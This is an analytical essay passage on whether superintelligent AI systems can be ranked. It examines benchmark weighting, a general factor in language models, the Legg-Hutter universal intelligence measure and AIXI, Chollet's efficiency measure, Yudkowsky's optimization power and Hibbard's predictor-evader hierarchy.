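Chilson and Schwitzgebel don't think IQ tests can settle the question. Language models already score above the human average on them. In people, skill at these puzzles may go along with more general abilities, but the same need not be true of machines. They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and subhuman at others, and they would drop the progression from narrow AI to AGI to superintelligence.

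They make a good case that there is no single correct weighting, but we can still rank two systems overall whenever all the plausible metrics agree. They grant, for example, that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrower than humans "by almost any plausible metric". Suppose everybody accepted that none of the three tests should count for more than 1.2 times as much as another, and that the scores were in comparable units. B would then be ahead of A on every acceptable weighting, although it doesn't dominate A. This is still a partial order, but it ranks more pairs than dominance does.

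Weights are also easier to defend when the systems have a particular job to do. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) listed 18 cognitive capabilities, including working memory and the ability to reason about what others think, and asked 410 employees in six occupational domains how important they were for their work. They used the answers to weight the profiles of six AI systems. The profiles varied more across capabilities than across model families, so a single average would have hidden much of the variation.

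The kinds of work drew on much the same core capabilities, which suggests that many employers could agree on rough weights. Those weights would show which system is better suited to present-day office work, but they would be less helpful for comparing two systems wanted mainly for work no human can do.

### The reply from a general factor

Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that a single scale loses a lot of information to the extent that different abilities are only weakly correlated. If the correlations are strong, it may lose very little. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on different mental tests tend to rise and fall together, and proposed a single general intelligence, *g*, to explain this. When scores do rise together, whichever of Model X and Model Y is well ahead on one test is probably ahead on the others too.

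A common way to measure how far scores rise together is to rescale the tests so that their scores are equally spread out, then find the weighted sum on which the systems differ most. Statisticians call this sum the first principal component and ask what share of the total variance (a measure of spread) it explains. If there are *K* tests and every pair has the same positive correlation *r*, the share is

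(1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) / *K*.

With five tests, that is 20 per cent if the scores are unrelated and 90 per cent if *r* is 0.875.

Language models show a strong general factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews a study of 29 models in which benchmarks had an average pairwise correlation of 0.56, and another, by Ilić and Gignac, in which a general factor accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variance. It concludes that many of the benchmarks measure the same thing. A general factor can come from the choice of tests as well as from the systems. For example, ten tests of book learning would probably produce one.

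### The rise and fall of G

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, studied how this factor changed over time, using scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. Only 42 per cent of the possible scores are available, because old models were not tested on the newer benchmarks and companies stopped reporting results on the older ones.

Scores on eight benchmarks were positively correlated in all 28 pairs, with an average correlation of 0.82. Krakauer then analysed the 19 models with scores on all five of his core tests, which cover general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. The first principal component, which he calls G, explained 90 per cent of the variance in their scores. He gives 40 to 60 per cent as typical for human test-takers.

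Part of that 90 per cent reflects improvement over time. Models from 2023 are worse at nearly everything than models from 2025, so pooling them makes scores on all the tests rise together. When Krakauer removed the trend over time from each test, G still explained 77 per cent, so there is a substantial general factor even among models of about the same date.

He also divided the models into four periods and repeated the analysis on four of the tests, leaving out advanced science.

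| Period | Models | Variance explained by G |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that companies at first all used bigger models and more data, and then began to specialise in areas such as long chains of reasoning and the use of software tools. That may be right, but the evidence comes from few models. The drop to 64 per cent is based on four models, too few for his significance test, and he says he can't confirm a second factor. The fall from 92 to 80 per cent is better supported, since it also appears on all five tests, as a fall from 92 to 77, but that compares two groups of only seven models.

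He also reports that once he subtracts G from the five core tests, seven of the ten correlations between the remainders are negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as a sign that models trade one skill for another. The average, at least, is not evidence of that. The five tests have almost equal weights in G, so each model's remainders add up to roughly zero, and a high remainder on one test has to be offset by low ones on others. With five tests of similar spread, this forces the average correlation to be close to −1/4, whether or not the models specialise. Which pairs stay positive is more informative. Competition mathematics still correlates positively with advanced science, and school mathematics with programming.

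### Does the general factor continue above the human range?

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number for each AI system, is most useful if the correlations between benchmark scores stay strong among the most capable systems. There is some reason to expect this. The general factor, g, remained when Krakauer removed the trend over time, and it also appeared among models released within a few months of each other. If more computing power and better training keep improving most abilities at once, systems far more capable than humans might still differ mainly in overall ability.

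But a correlation depends on which systems and tests are included, and it usually weakens when the systems are close in ability. Suppose each test score is the sum of a common ability and a part specific to that test. If the common ability has a variance of 9 across all systems and each specific part has a variance of 1, any two tests have a correlation of 9/10, and with four tests the first principal component explains 92.5 per cent of the variance. If the common ability has a variance of only 1 among the leading systems, the correlation falls to 1/2 and the share to 62.5 per cent, although the tests and the variance of the specific parts are the same. Those shares are close to the 92 and 64 per cent in Krakauer's table, so a narrower range of common ability could produce a similar fall without any new specialisation.

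A general factor works very well for comparing a model from 2023 with one from 2025, but ranking systems is hardest when they are close. When two leading systems have nearly the same general ability, their specific strengths decide which does better on most tests, so their order again depends on how the tests are weighted. On Krakauer's scale, where the weakest of the 19 models gets 0 and the strongest gets 100, o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 both score 100.

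The models in these studies are also alike because companies built them in similar ways, trained them on overlapping text from the internet and tried to improve their scores on the same well-known benchmarks. Two superintelligent systems with different designs might not share a general factor. Researchers can't use current tests to find out, because scores bunch together near the maximum, and the harder tests that replace them could correlate differently.

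So we can't assume that scores on different tests are correlated above the human range, and measuring the correlation there would take a good number of superintelligent systems. Two would not be enough, because the correlation between any two tests without ties would be exactly 1 if the same system scored higher on both and exactly −1 if it didn't.

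## Does a universal formula for intelligence settle the ranking?

One way to avoid arguing about which tests to combine is to use every possible test. In *Universal Intelligence*, the computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed a formula that adds up how well a system does in every environment a computer could simulate. They started with an informal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then expressed each part mathematically. The formula gives any system that can act and receive information a single number, the Legg-Hutter score, so in principle it can compare any two such systems.

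### Building the score

The formula treats the system we are measuring as an agent, which chooses actions, and everything it deals with as an environment, which responds with observations and rewards. In Legg and Hutter's example, a player guesses how many of two coins will land heads when tossed, and wins a dollar for a correct guess. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation and the dollar is the reward. With fair coins, the best guess is always one head, but a good player will notice if the coins are biased and change the guess. Chess fits the same pattern, with a reward for winning, and so does almost any other task.

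An agent's result in one environment is its total reward, which depends on when we stop counting. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 a turn, while another explores for 80 turns, averaging 0.2 a turn, and then earns 1 a turn. After 100 turns the quick agent leads by about 90 to 36, but after 1,000 turns the explorer leads by 936 to about 900. Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, however long the agent plays, so that the tester doesn't have to choose a stopping point or a rate at which later rewards count for less. Such an environment can't keep giving rewards at the same rate forever, so each one has its own balance between early and late rewards.

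The list contains every environment of this kind whose responses, or the probabilities of those responses, a computer program could calculate. There are infinitely many, so they can't all have the same weight, and Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones. Their reason is Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although the formula 2*k*<sup>4</sup> − 20*k*<sup>3</sup> + 70*k*<sup>2</sup> − 98*k* + 48 also fits the four numbers and gives 58 as the next number. Legg and Hutter wanted a score that would, on average, reward agents for preferring the simpler pattern.

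They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, written *K*, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. The results of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list, so their complexity is about a trillion bits. The complexity of an environment is the length of the shortest program that describes it. The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, so we also have to choose a computer, called the reference machine.

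The score of an agent *π* is then

*Υ*(*π*) = Σ<sub>*μ*</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> *V*(*π*, *μ*),

where the sum runs over all the environments *μ* on the list and *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward we expect *π* to earn in *μ*. Every extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An environment with a complexity of 3 has a weight of 1/8, and one with a complexity of 10 has a weight of 1/1,024. Legg and Hutter use a way of writing programs that keeps the sum of all the weights from exceeding 1, so the score also lies between 0 and 1.

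### An order without people in it

IQ would be a poor alternative for machines. An IQ score shows where somebody stands in a population, but Legg and Hutter point out that some machines might perform many orders of magnitude better than others. A machine's IQ score also needn't reflect its general ability, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel note. According to *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011), Sanghi and Dowe gave classic IQ tests to some simple programs in 2003 and got results similar to a human's.

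The Legg-Hutter score doesn't refer to humans. Legg and Hutter don't know how well a person would do, and they suggest that people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from the senses.

The score gives every agent one number, so it puts them in a total order. An average over a fixed list of tests does too, but somebody has to choose the tests, the units and the weights. The universal formula includes every computable environment, restricts the units by limiting total reward to at most 1, and sets the weights by program length.

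Legg and Hutter work out the order of a few simple agents. One that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after each observation scores higher than one that acts at random. An agent that remembers the last two turns scores higher still. If it also plans two turns ahead, its score rises again, because it will accept a turn without reward to get a larger reward on the next. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores lower than the simplest agent that keeps a table, because chess is just one environment and has a small weight. But Legg and Hutter add that with more complex agents it is usually difficult to establish which scores higher. Any two superintelligent systems would presumably be complex agents of this kind.

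The scale also has a maximum, which is the score of AIXI, a theoretical agent Hutter had already designed. AIXI treats every computable environment as a possible description of the one it is in. It starts with the formula's weights, adjusts them according to how well each environment fits its observations, and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward. The formula measures expected reward under the same starting weights, so no agent can have a higher weighted average, though others can do better in particular environments. No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in every case, so no computer can run AIXI, and real systems can only approach its score.

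### Changing the reference machine

The ranking of two agents can depend on the reference machine. Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and a card game. Agent A earns 1 in the maze and 0 in the card game, and agent B earns the reverse. The table shows their scores under two reference machines.

| | Complexity of the maze | Complexity of the card game | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
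| Machine 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.125 | 0.031 |
| Machine 2 | 6 | 4 | 0.016 | 0.063 |

A's score is four times B's on machine 1, and B's is four times A's on machine 2, although neither system has changed. Real programming languages also weight environments differently. Legg and Veness (2011) note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that a machine resembling Lisp would give more weight to environments that lists describe compactly, and one resembling Prolog to environments with logical rules.

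Any reference machine can run programs written for any other if we add a translator, so switching machines changes every complexity by at most the length of the longer of the two translators. A 100-bit difference hardly matters for the complexity of a billion-bit file, but in the formula it changes an environment's weight by a factor of 2<sup>100</sup>, and the environments with the most weight have programs much shorter than 100 bits.

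If complexities can change by up to *c* bits in either direction, any agent's score can rise or fall by a factor of up to 2<sup>*c*</sup>. A is therefore guaranteed to stay ahead of B only if its score is more than 2<sup>2*c*</sup> times B's, which is a factor of about a million for *c* = 10. Two systems that both score more than half of AIXI's maximum are less than a factor of two apart, but even for *c* = 1 the guarantee requires a factor of more than four. Their order might survive a change of machine, but the translator argument is not enough to prove it.

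### What Leike and Hutter proved

Legg and Hutter admitted that changing the reference machine could change the order, but they expected little effect on highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple. Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) examined what happens without that restriction in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They use a universal prior, which gives every environment a positive weight, and the weights add up to at most 1. Choosing a reference machine is one way to choose such a prior. Their set of environments is slightly wider than the original, and they count later rewards for less instead of limiting the total reward.

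"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" proves that for any version of AIXI, some universal prior gives it a score close to 0 while other agents score close to 1. Suppose AIXI's first move is to go left. We can build an environment that never gives any reward if the agent's first move is left, and gives full reward forever if it is anything else. If a new prior gives this environment 0.999 of the weight and divides the remaining 0.001 among all the environments in the old proportions, that same AIXI scores at most 0.001. An agent that starts by going right scores at least 0.999, even if it acts at random afterwards.

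For any policy (a rule for choosing actions) that a computer could follow, there is also a universal prior that puts its score as close as we like to the maximum. Leike and Hutter construct this prior by giving most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. They call it a dogmatic prior, because an AIXI that used it would not depart from the policy unless it expected very little reward from following it. The policy could even be to do nothing, and though the maximum score may then be low, no agent could score much higher.

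If an agent only values rewards from a fixed number of turns, there is also a universal prior that makes those rewards independent of the agent's actions, so every policy gets the same score.

Dominance would let us avoid weights altogether, but it doesn't help either. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal over all computable environments, which means that no other policy dominates it. Suppose that A dominates B. They must act differently at some point, so take the first history after which they do so and A goes on to earn more. One environment on the list replays that history and then pays the full reward for ever to an agent that makes B's move, and nothing to any other. B does better than A in this environment, so A doesn't dominate B after all. (The team of agents that dominated both its members in an earlier example would need a narrower list of environments than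 this.)

We can also use the same environment to control which system scores higher. If we give it nearly all the weight, B scores higher than A, and if we then change it to reward A's move instead, A scores higher. So if two systems ever act differently after the same history, while rewards still matter, we can choose a universal prior to put either one ahead.

These priors are contrived, and Leike and Hutter say we should regard the machines behind them as unnatural. Nobody would choose a reference machine on which almost all the weight depends on an agent's first move. The theorems show that we need a reason for choosing one machine over another, and that the formula doesn't provide one. Because their examples are contrived, the theorems don't show that two sensible machines would often rank two superintelligent systems differently.

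### When both systems have mastered the simple environments

Suppose we agree on a reference machine. The weights add up to at most 1, so some finite list of environments has at least 99.9 per cent of the total weight. Two systems that do equally well in all of those environments can differ by at most 0.001 in their scores, whatever they do in the infinitely many others. A difference this small still ranks them, but we would need to know both scores very precisely to detect it.

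Small differences in simple environments can also outweigh large ones in complex environments. Suppose A earns 0.999 in an environment with a complexity of 5, and B earns 0.998, perhaps because A spots a pattern one turn sooner. That gives A a lead of 0.001 × 2<sup>−5</sup>, or about 0.00003. An environment with a complexity of 20 has a weight of only about 0.000001, so B would need 33 of them in which it earns 1 and A earns 0 to catch up. If their complexity were 40, B would need more than 34 million.

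This may exaggerate the problem, because there are many more complex environments than simple ones. Legg and Veness generated 200,000 random programs in a very simple language and found that programs of 20 or more symbols carried a substantial share of the total weight. Programs of fewer than five symbols produced dull environments, but by 30 symbols many of the environments seemed incomprehensible to the two researchers. A system that is generally better at complex environments could therefore gain a little from each of a huge number of them.

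A simple environment can also be hard, because Kolmogorov complexity measures the length of an environment's shortest description, not how difficult it is to do well there. Legg and Hutter give the example of a very complex environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Conversely, a short program can multiply two enormous prime numbers, show the agent the product and reward it for finding the two primes, which may take far more computing power than any existing system has. Two superintelligent systems could well differ on problems like this one, so the score may separate strong systems better than the phrase "simple environments" suggests. That depends on how much of the weight goes to environments that are both simple and hard, which Legg and Hutter don't estimate.

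### Why should simpler environments count for more?

The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, approve of measuring intelligence by how well an agent makes decisions in a wide range of environments, but they object to giving simpler environments more weight. They know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments are more likely, and Manski had warned against appeals to Occam's razor in earlier work. In their view, science suggests that simplicity and complexity exist side by side. For example, elementary particles combine into planets and galaxies, and chips combine into computers and the internet.

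Dominitz and Manski also say that "simplicity" is vague, that people interpret it very differently, and that superintelligent machines might too. Machine learning researchers have good reasons to prefer simple hypotheses, such as saving computation and predicting new data better. But Dominitz and Manski cite work by Sterkenburg showing that one can defend this preference without assuming that the truth is simple.

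Once Legg and Hutter have chosen a reference machine, their definition of simplicity is exact, so the charge of vagueness is a little unfair. But people who disagree about what is simple can choose different machines, so the disagreement remains. Legg and Hutter can also partly defend their weights, because infinitely many environments must share a finite total, so very complex environments must eventually get little weight each. However, the weight doesn't have to halve with each extra bit of complexity, or start falling at the simplest environment. We could give the most weight to environments with a complexity of 1,000 bits and still have a finite total.

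The objection matters more for ranking two superintelligent systems than for ranking a chess computer below a flexible learner. If A is better in simple environments and B is better in complex ones, their order depends on the assumption that Dominitz and Manski reject. Their own approach, decision theory, wouldn't settle the order either. It first eliminates any option that another option dominates and then has to choose among the rest, and they say there is no uniquely best way to make that choice. If the options are policies and the possible environments are all the computable ones, Leike and Hutter's theorem means the first step eliminates nothing.

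### Natural machines and narrower tasks

One reply is to find a natural reference machine. Legg and Hutter suggest limiting the machine's complexity. Müller looked for a stable set of probabilities for weighting the machines, based on how easily each could simulate the others. Leike and Hutter describe his attempt as remarkable but unsuccessful, because no such set exists.

We could instead require short translators in both directions between our machine and a standard one. This would limit how far anyone could distort the weights, but we would still have to choose the standard machine, and some bad machines would still qualify. For example, Leike and Hutter construct a machine that makes AIXI follow a chosen policy as long as it expects a reward above 1/1,000. This machine needs only 10 extra bits to run programs written for the standard machine. The translator in the other direction has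 to include the chosen policy, but a policy of doing nothing is very short.

Legg and Veness instead suggest using a complex machine that resembles the real world. One version might have three-dimensional space and elementary physics built in, and a perfect version would weight each challenge by its real likelihood. Such a machine would produce rankings that are more useful to us, but it would be much harder to build. Two people who disagreed about which problems a superintelligence would face would also build different machines.

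They also expect the choice of machine to matter less if agents can practise on sample environments before the test. Practice would help an agent that failed because of its first move, since after getting no reward it could try a different move on the next attempt. It might not help an agent with a dogmatic prior, which never departs from its usual policy as long as that policy brings reasonably good rewards.

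Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, suggested another option, narrowing the class to tasks of human interest. If we exclude all other tasks, many of the guarantees about AIXI no longer hold. We could instead give the other tasks less weight, for example by changing the reference machine. Either way, the ranking of two systems could depend on which tasks we decide are of interest.

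The DeepMind paper avoids most of these difficulties because it uses the score only as a way of thinking about ever more general abilities and never calculates it for a real system. That is reasonable, and Leike and Hutter likewise allow that AIXI may still serve as a gold standard, but using the score this way can't show which of two particular systems is ahead.

Genewein and colleagues also point out that AIXI is a learning algorithm. The fair comparison is therefore with a language model's design and training method, not the finished model. To compare a finished model with AIXI, we have to give AIXI the same training data first. A company with an excellent training method but little data might score higher than a rival with a poorer method, even if the rival's finished system is better at everything a customer wants.

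### Tests based on the formula

Nobody can calculate the Legg-Hutter score exactly, but researchers can test agents on a sample of environments. The C-test, a related test from 1998, asked people to continue sequences of letters whose complexity its designers had calculated. For example, the sequence *a*, *d*, *g*, *j* continues with *m* and has a complexity of 9 on their measure, which takes into account a program's running time as well as its length. According to Legg and Veness, finding the complexity of a 15-symbol program required running more than two trillion programs. The C-test also leaves out interaction, so it can't measure how well an agent explores.

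In *Measuring universal intelligence* (2010), Hernández-Orallo and Dowe proposed an interactive test that an examiner can stop at any time, with a more accurate result the longer it runs. New Atlas reported that it was meant for any subject, biological or not, and for any level of intelligence or speed, which would include two superintelligent systems even if one thinks a thousand times faster than the other. In related experiments by Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, in small environments with three, six or nine states, people did no better than Q-learning, a simple algorithm from 1989 that learns how much reward each action is likely to bring in each situation. Legg and Veness suspect that this was because the environments had a simple random structure, which suits algorithms better than people. A test on which people do no better than Q-learning seems poorly suited to identifying a superintelligence,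 and even less suited to ranking two.

Legg and Veness built a test called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. They generated random programs in BF, a tiny programming language, and used each one as an environment. Shorter programs are more likely to come up at random, so they get more weight without anyone having to calculate *K*. Some programs never stop, so Legg and Veness discarded any that took more than 1,000 steps to respond to an action. They also ran each program a second time with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random scores zero.

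They tested six kinds of agent, most of them on 10,000 sampled programs. On runs of 100,000 turns the order, from lowest to highest, was:

1. an agent that acts at random;
2. an agent that tracks the average reward of each action and ignores its observations;
3. a basic version of Q-learning;
4. a more general version of Q-learning;
5. a version that also adjusts its own learning rate;
6. MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI.

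This was the expected order. On shorter runs the other agents kept their order, but MC-AIXI no longer came first, apparently because its complex model of the world takes longer to learn. As with the quick agent and the explorer, the ranking depends on how long the test runs, and any real test has to end at some point. Giving MC-AIXI more computation for planning consistently raised its score, while letting it learn bigger models helped only up to a point.

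The ranking stayed much the same when Legg and Veness made small changes to the reference machine, such as using 2, 10 or 20 symbols instead of 5. But they tried only one basic machine. They find it somewhat encouraging that the first one they tried gave sensible results, and say that others would have to test more machines.

They checked the method by confirming that agents they expected to be more intelligent scored higher. This works for comparing Q-learning with random actions because people already know which is better. We wouldn't know that about two systems that both far surpass us, so if the weaker-looking one scored higher, we couldn't tell whether it was really ahead or the test had gone wrong.

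Sampling also makes small differences hard to detect. Suppose A and B differ only in environments with a combined weight of one in a million. With 10,000 samples, there is about a 1 per cent chance of drawing at least one of those environments. Legg and Veness reduce the noise by testing both agents on the same sample of programs, so that neither gets an easier set. This doesn't help if the sample contains no program on which the agents perform differently.

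MC-AIXI also needed far more computation than the other agents, and neither the AIQ test nor the Legg-Hutter score takes this into account. Legg and Hutter deliberately left resources out of their measure. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the person just because it had a smaller brain. They consider efficient algorithms a key goal of AI research, but they don't include efficiency in the definition of intelligence. Others disagree, including the AI researcher François Chollet, who defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

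## Can intelligence be measured by efficiency, by unlikely results or by what a system can prove?

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) starts from the observation that developers can make a system skilled at a task by building in their own knowledge of it or by letting the system practise almost without limit. For example, a lookup table could store past situations and respond to a new one by copying the response to the most similar one stored. With enough data it could master any video game, but few people would call it intelligent. OpenAI Five, a program that beat top human players at the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play. Once the public could play against it, people who weren't champions took only days to find strategies that reliably beat it.

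### Skill for the information used

Chollet's measure of efficiency therefore divides skill by the information that went into it. For a single task, it is roughly

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

Skill is the system's average score after training. Priors are what it knew about the task at the start. Experience is the relevant new information that training offered it. A slow learner accumulates more experience, because information it hasn't yet learned still counts as new when it appears again. Generalisation difficulty is high when doing well in the test takes much more than the simplest behaviour that would have worked in training. Chollet averages the result over a set of tasks, which he calls the scope, and weights each task by how much we value skill at it.

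Chollet measures priors, experience and generalisation difficulty as fractions of the length of the shortest program that solves the task. Suppose that program is 1,000 bits long and systems A and B both start with 200 relevant bits, so each has priors of 0.2. A reaches the required skill after 300 bits of experience and B after 800. If skill is 1 and generalisation difficulty is 0.5 for both, A scores (1 × 0.5)/(0.2 + 0.3) = 1 and B scores (1 × 0.5)/(0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5. By this measure A is twice as intelligent as B on this task, although both end up equally good at it.

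A system that can already do the task before training has nothing left to generalise, so its generalisation difficulty is close to 0 and so is its score. Chollet intends this, because he attributes intelligence to the process that produces a skill, not to the skill itself. But the result is awkward for ranking two superintelligent systems. If A can already design vaccines and B needs a month of training first, B scores higher on vaccine design, although most people would want A in an epidemic.

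### The conditions for a fair comparison

Chollet compares the intelligence of two systems by how efficiently they learn, not by the highest skill they reach. He sets three conditions for a fair comparison. Both systems must be able to learn the same scope of tasks. The comparison must use a fixed level of skill that both can reach, because efficiency means little if one learner stops at beginner level and the other goes on to mastery. They should also start with similar knowledge, since the formula can account for different priors in theory, but nobody can fully measure them in practice. The more intelligent system is then the one that needs less experience, on average, to reach the fixed level.

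Measuring intelligence gets harder above the human level. Chollet rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to put every agent on one absolute scale, and he thinks we can currently assess intelligence meaningfully only on tasks relevant to humans. Two superintelligent systems might differ mostly on other tasks.

The order can also depend on the skill level at which we compare the systems. Suppose A needs 10 practice cases to reach 60 per cent accuracy and 1,000 to reach 90 per cent, while B needs 50 and 200. A is the more efficient learner at 60 per cent and B at 90 per cent. If A can reach 99 per cent and B never can, Chollet's conditions rule out a comparison at 99 per cent, even though A's ability to reach that level may be the difference we care about most.

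To deal with priors, Chollet proposes tests that assume only what people seem to know from birth, such as that objects persist, that agents have goals, and how small numbers and simple shapes work. His own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of puzzles on coloured grids, with about three worked examples for each. The score is the share of puzzles solved. ARC is designed to limit priors and experience instead of measuring them and dividing by them. Chollet says we shouldn't use such a test on systems with more extensive built-in knowledge, which probably rules out any superintelligent system.

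### How a budget can reverse the order

Chollet's formula counts only information, but he notes that one could also count computing power, time, energy or the risks a system runs while learning. Suppose we give two systems the same tasks and limit the resources they may use on each task.

| Budget per task | Solved by A | Solved by B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 dollar | 60% | 40% |
| 1,000 dollars | 70% | 90% |

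A leads by 20 points on a budget of 1 dollar, and B leads by 20 points on a budget of 1,000 dollars. If each system improves by a steady amount whenever the budget grows tenfold, they solve the same share, 65 per cent, at about 32 dollars. A firm with a million routine jobs should probably buy A, and a laboratory with one very hard problem should probably buy B.

Dividing tasks solved by cost doesn't settle which system is ahead. A solves 0.6 tasks per dollar at the lower budget and B solves 0.0009 at the higher one, which makes A look more than 600 times as good. But A's ratio drops to 0.0007 at the higher budget, even though it solves more tasks there. Both systems have their best ratio at the cheapest setting, so the ratio gives almost no credit for problems that are expensive to solve.

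The economist Robin Hanson, quoted in Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), suggested a better approach, which is to describe a system's output on a task with a production function, as economists do for a factory. The function gives the output for each combination of inputs, so it keeps the whole curve. If A's curve is above B's at every budget, A is ahead. If the curves cross, we have to name a budget to say which system is ahead. This is dominance again, with budgets in place of tasks, and it leaves some pairs unranked for the same reason.

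### Counting how unlikely a result is

Another approach ignores how a system learned and looks only at what it achieves. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts from the idea that a powerful intelligence steers the world towards outcomes it prefers, and asks how small a target it hits. To find out, we list the possible outcomes, rank them by the system's preferences and work out what share are at least as good as the one it achieved. Its optimization power, in bits, is then

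−log<sub>2</sub>(share of outcomes at least as good).

Suppose a delivery company has 1,024 possible routes for a van. A planner that finds the best one scores 10 bits, because only one route in 1,024, or 2<sup>−10</sup> of them, is that good. A planner that finds the fourth best scores 8 bits, because one route in 256 is at least that good. The score rises by one bit each time the share of routes at least as good as the chosen one halves.

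The definition doesn't mention humans, so it still applies to systems that exceed human ability. But a system can score well by luck. Choosing at random from a large set scores about 1.4 bits on average, and about one random choice in 1,024 scores 10 bits or more, so we would need to see a system succeed repeatedly to tell ability from luck.

On a single task with agreed preferences, optimization power ranks results in the same order as those preferences. A better outcome never has more outcomes at or above it than a worse one, so it never scores fewer bits. The bits also measure how far apart two results are and let us combine results from different tasks, but both uses depend on which outcomes we list.

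For example, suppose A finds the best of the 1,024 routes, which scores 10 bits, and scores 3 bits on drawing up a staff timetable. B finds the 16th best route, which scores 6 bits, and scores 8 on the timetable. B leads by 14 to 13. Then suppose we add another 1,024 routes that we had left out because they differ from the others only in which side streets the van takes. If 240 of these rank between A's route and B's, and the rest rank below B's, A's route becomes the best of 2,048 and B's becomes the 256th best. A now scores 11 bits for its route and B scores 3, so A leads by 14 to 11, even though neither system has changed its plans.

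A higher score in bits doesn't always mean a harder task, either. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* compared printing ten million identical binary digits with printing ten million that play as a pleasant song. Only two strings do the first job, all zeros and all ones, so printing either scores 9,999,999 bits. Far more strings make a pleasant song, so composing one scores less, although a beginner could write the program for the first job in a few lines. Yudkowsky replied that the first job would be harder for somebody guessing at random, with no clue why each guess failed. He treats how impressive a solution looks to people as a separate and more complicated idea. His position is consistent, but it means that the system with more bits may not be the one we would call more intelligent.

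### Whose preferences?

To score a system, we also have to know its goal. Suppose 30 coin tosses give a jumbled sequence of heads and tails. If the system's goal was that exact sequence, it hit a target with odds of about one in a billion and scores 30 bits. If its goal was only to get the first toss right, it scores 1 bit. We can give any outcome the maximum score by supposing that the goal was exactly that outcome.

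Yudkowsky's answer is to infer a system's preferences from part of the evidence and test them on the rest. Assuming that a mind is at work has to shorten our description of everything we observe. Saying that it wanted this particular sequence of tosses takes about 30 bits, as many as listing the tosses, so the description gets no shorter. A goal that keeps predicting new events does shorten it.

This may identify two systems' goals, but it doesn't make their scores comparable if those goals differ. Another reader imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin doesn't land heads on the next toss. Even if it vaporised the coin and then searched the universe to make sure, it would score no more than about 1 bit. If we gave both systems the same goal, we would only be measuring how well they do one job.

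### Tries and other advantages

Optimization power can come from things other than intelligence. In one reader's example, a village idiot who learns the password to a huge bank account can achieve more than Einstein. In another, a brilliant AI with no connection to the outside world can achieve nothing.

A system can also gain bits by trying more often. If it picks outcomes at random and keeps the best of 1,024, it scores about 10.8 bits on average, and the best of a million scores about 20.8. So random guessing with a million tries would beat a system that scores 15 bits on its only attempt. In *How to measure optimisation power*, a later discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant argued that the measure already accounts for extra attempts, because a system that runs out of time or memory achieves nothing. This holds if both systems face the same limits, which someone still has to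 set.

Dividing bits by tries has the same flaw as dividing tasks by dollars. A single random guess scores 1.4 bits per try, while the best of 1,024 scores about 0.01, so the same blind method looks over a hundred times better if it stops after one guess. When the forum reran the post, a commenter proposed bits per second, but then objected that this measure would rise in proportion to a machine's clock speed, even though speeding up a desk calculator a billionfold would not make it intelligent.

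Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", so it depends on the resources a system uses and the range of domains it can handle, not only on how many bits of optimization it achieves in one domain. He accepts that we can't calculate exact optimization power for most real problems, and offers the measure as a standard to think with, much as Leike and Hutter do with AIXI.

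### Ever stronger opponents

In *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments*, Hibbard (2011) wanted a test that always had a harder level. He objected that the Legg-Hutter score gives most of its weight to simple environments. He also pointed out that the version by Hernández-Orallo and Dowe uses a finite number of environments, so it can't distinguish between agents above some level.

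Hibbard's test is a guessing game. In each round two programs, a predictor and an evader, choose 0 or 1 at the same time. The predictor wins the round if the digits match, and the evader wins if they differ. A predictor beats an evader if, after some number of rounds, it never loses again. He sorts evaders into levels by how much computing time they may use, and each level includes all the evaders from the levels below it. A predictor's intelligence is the highest level at which it beats every evader.

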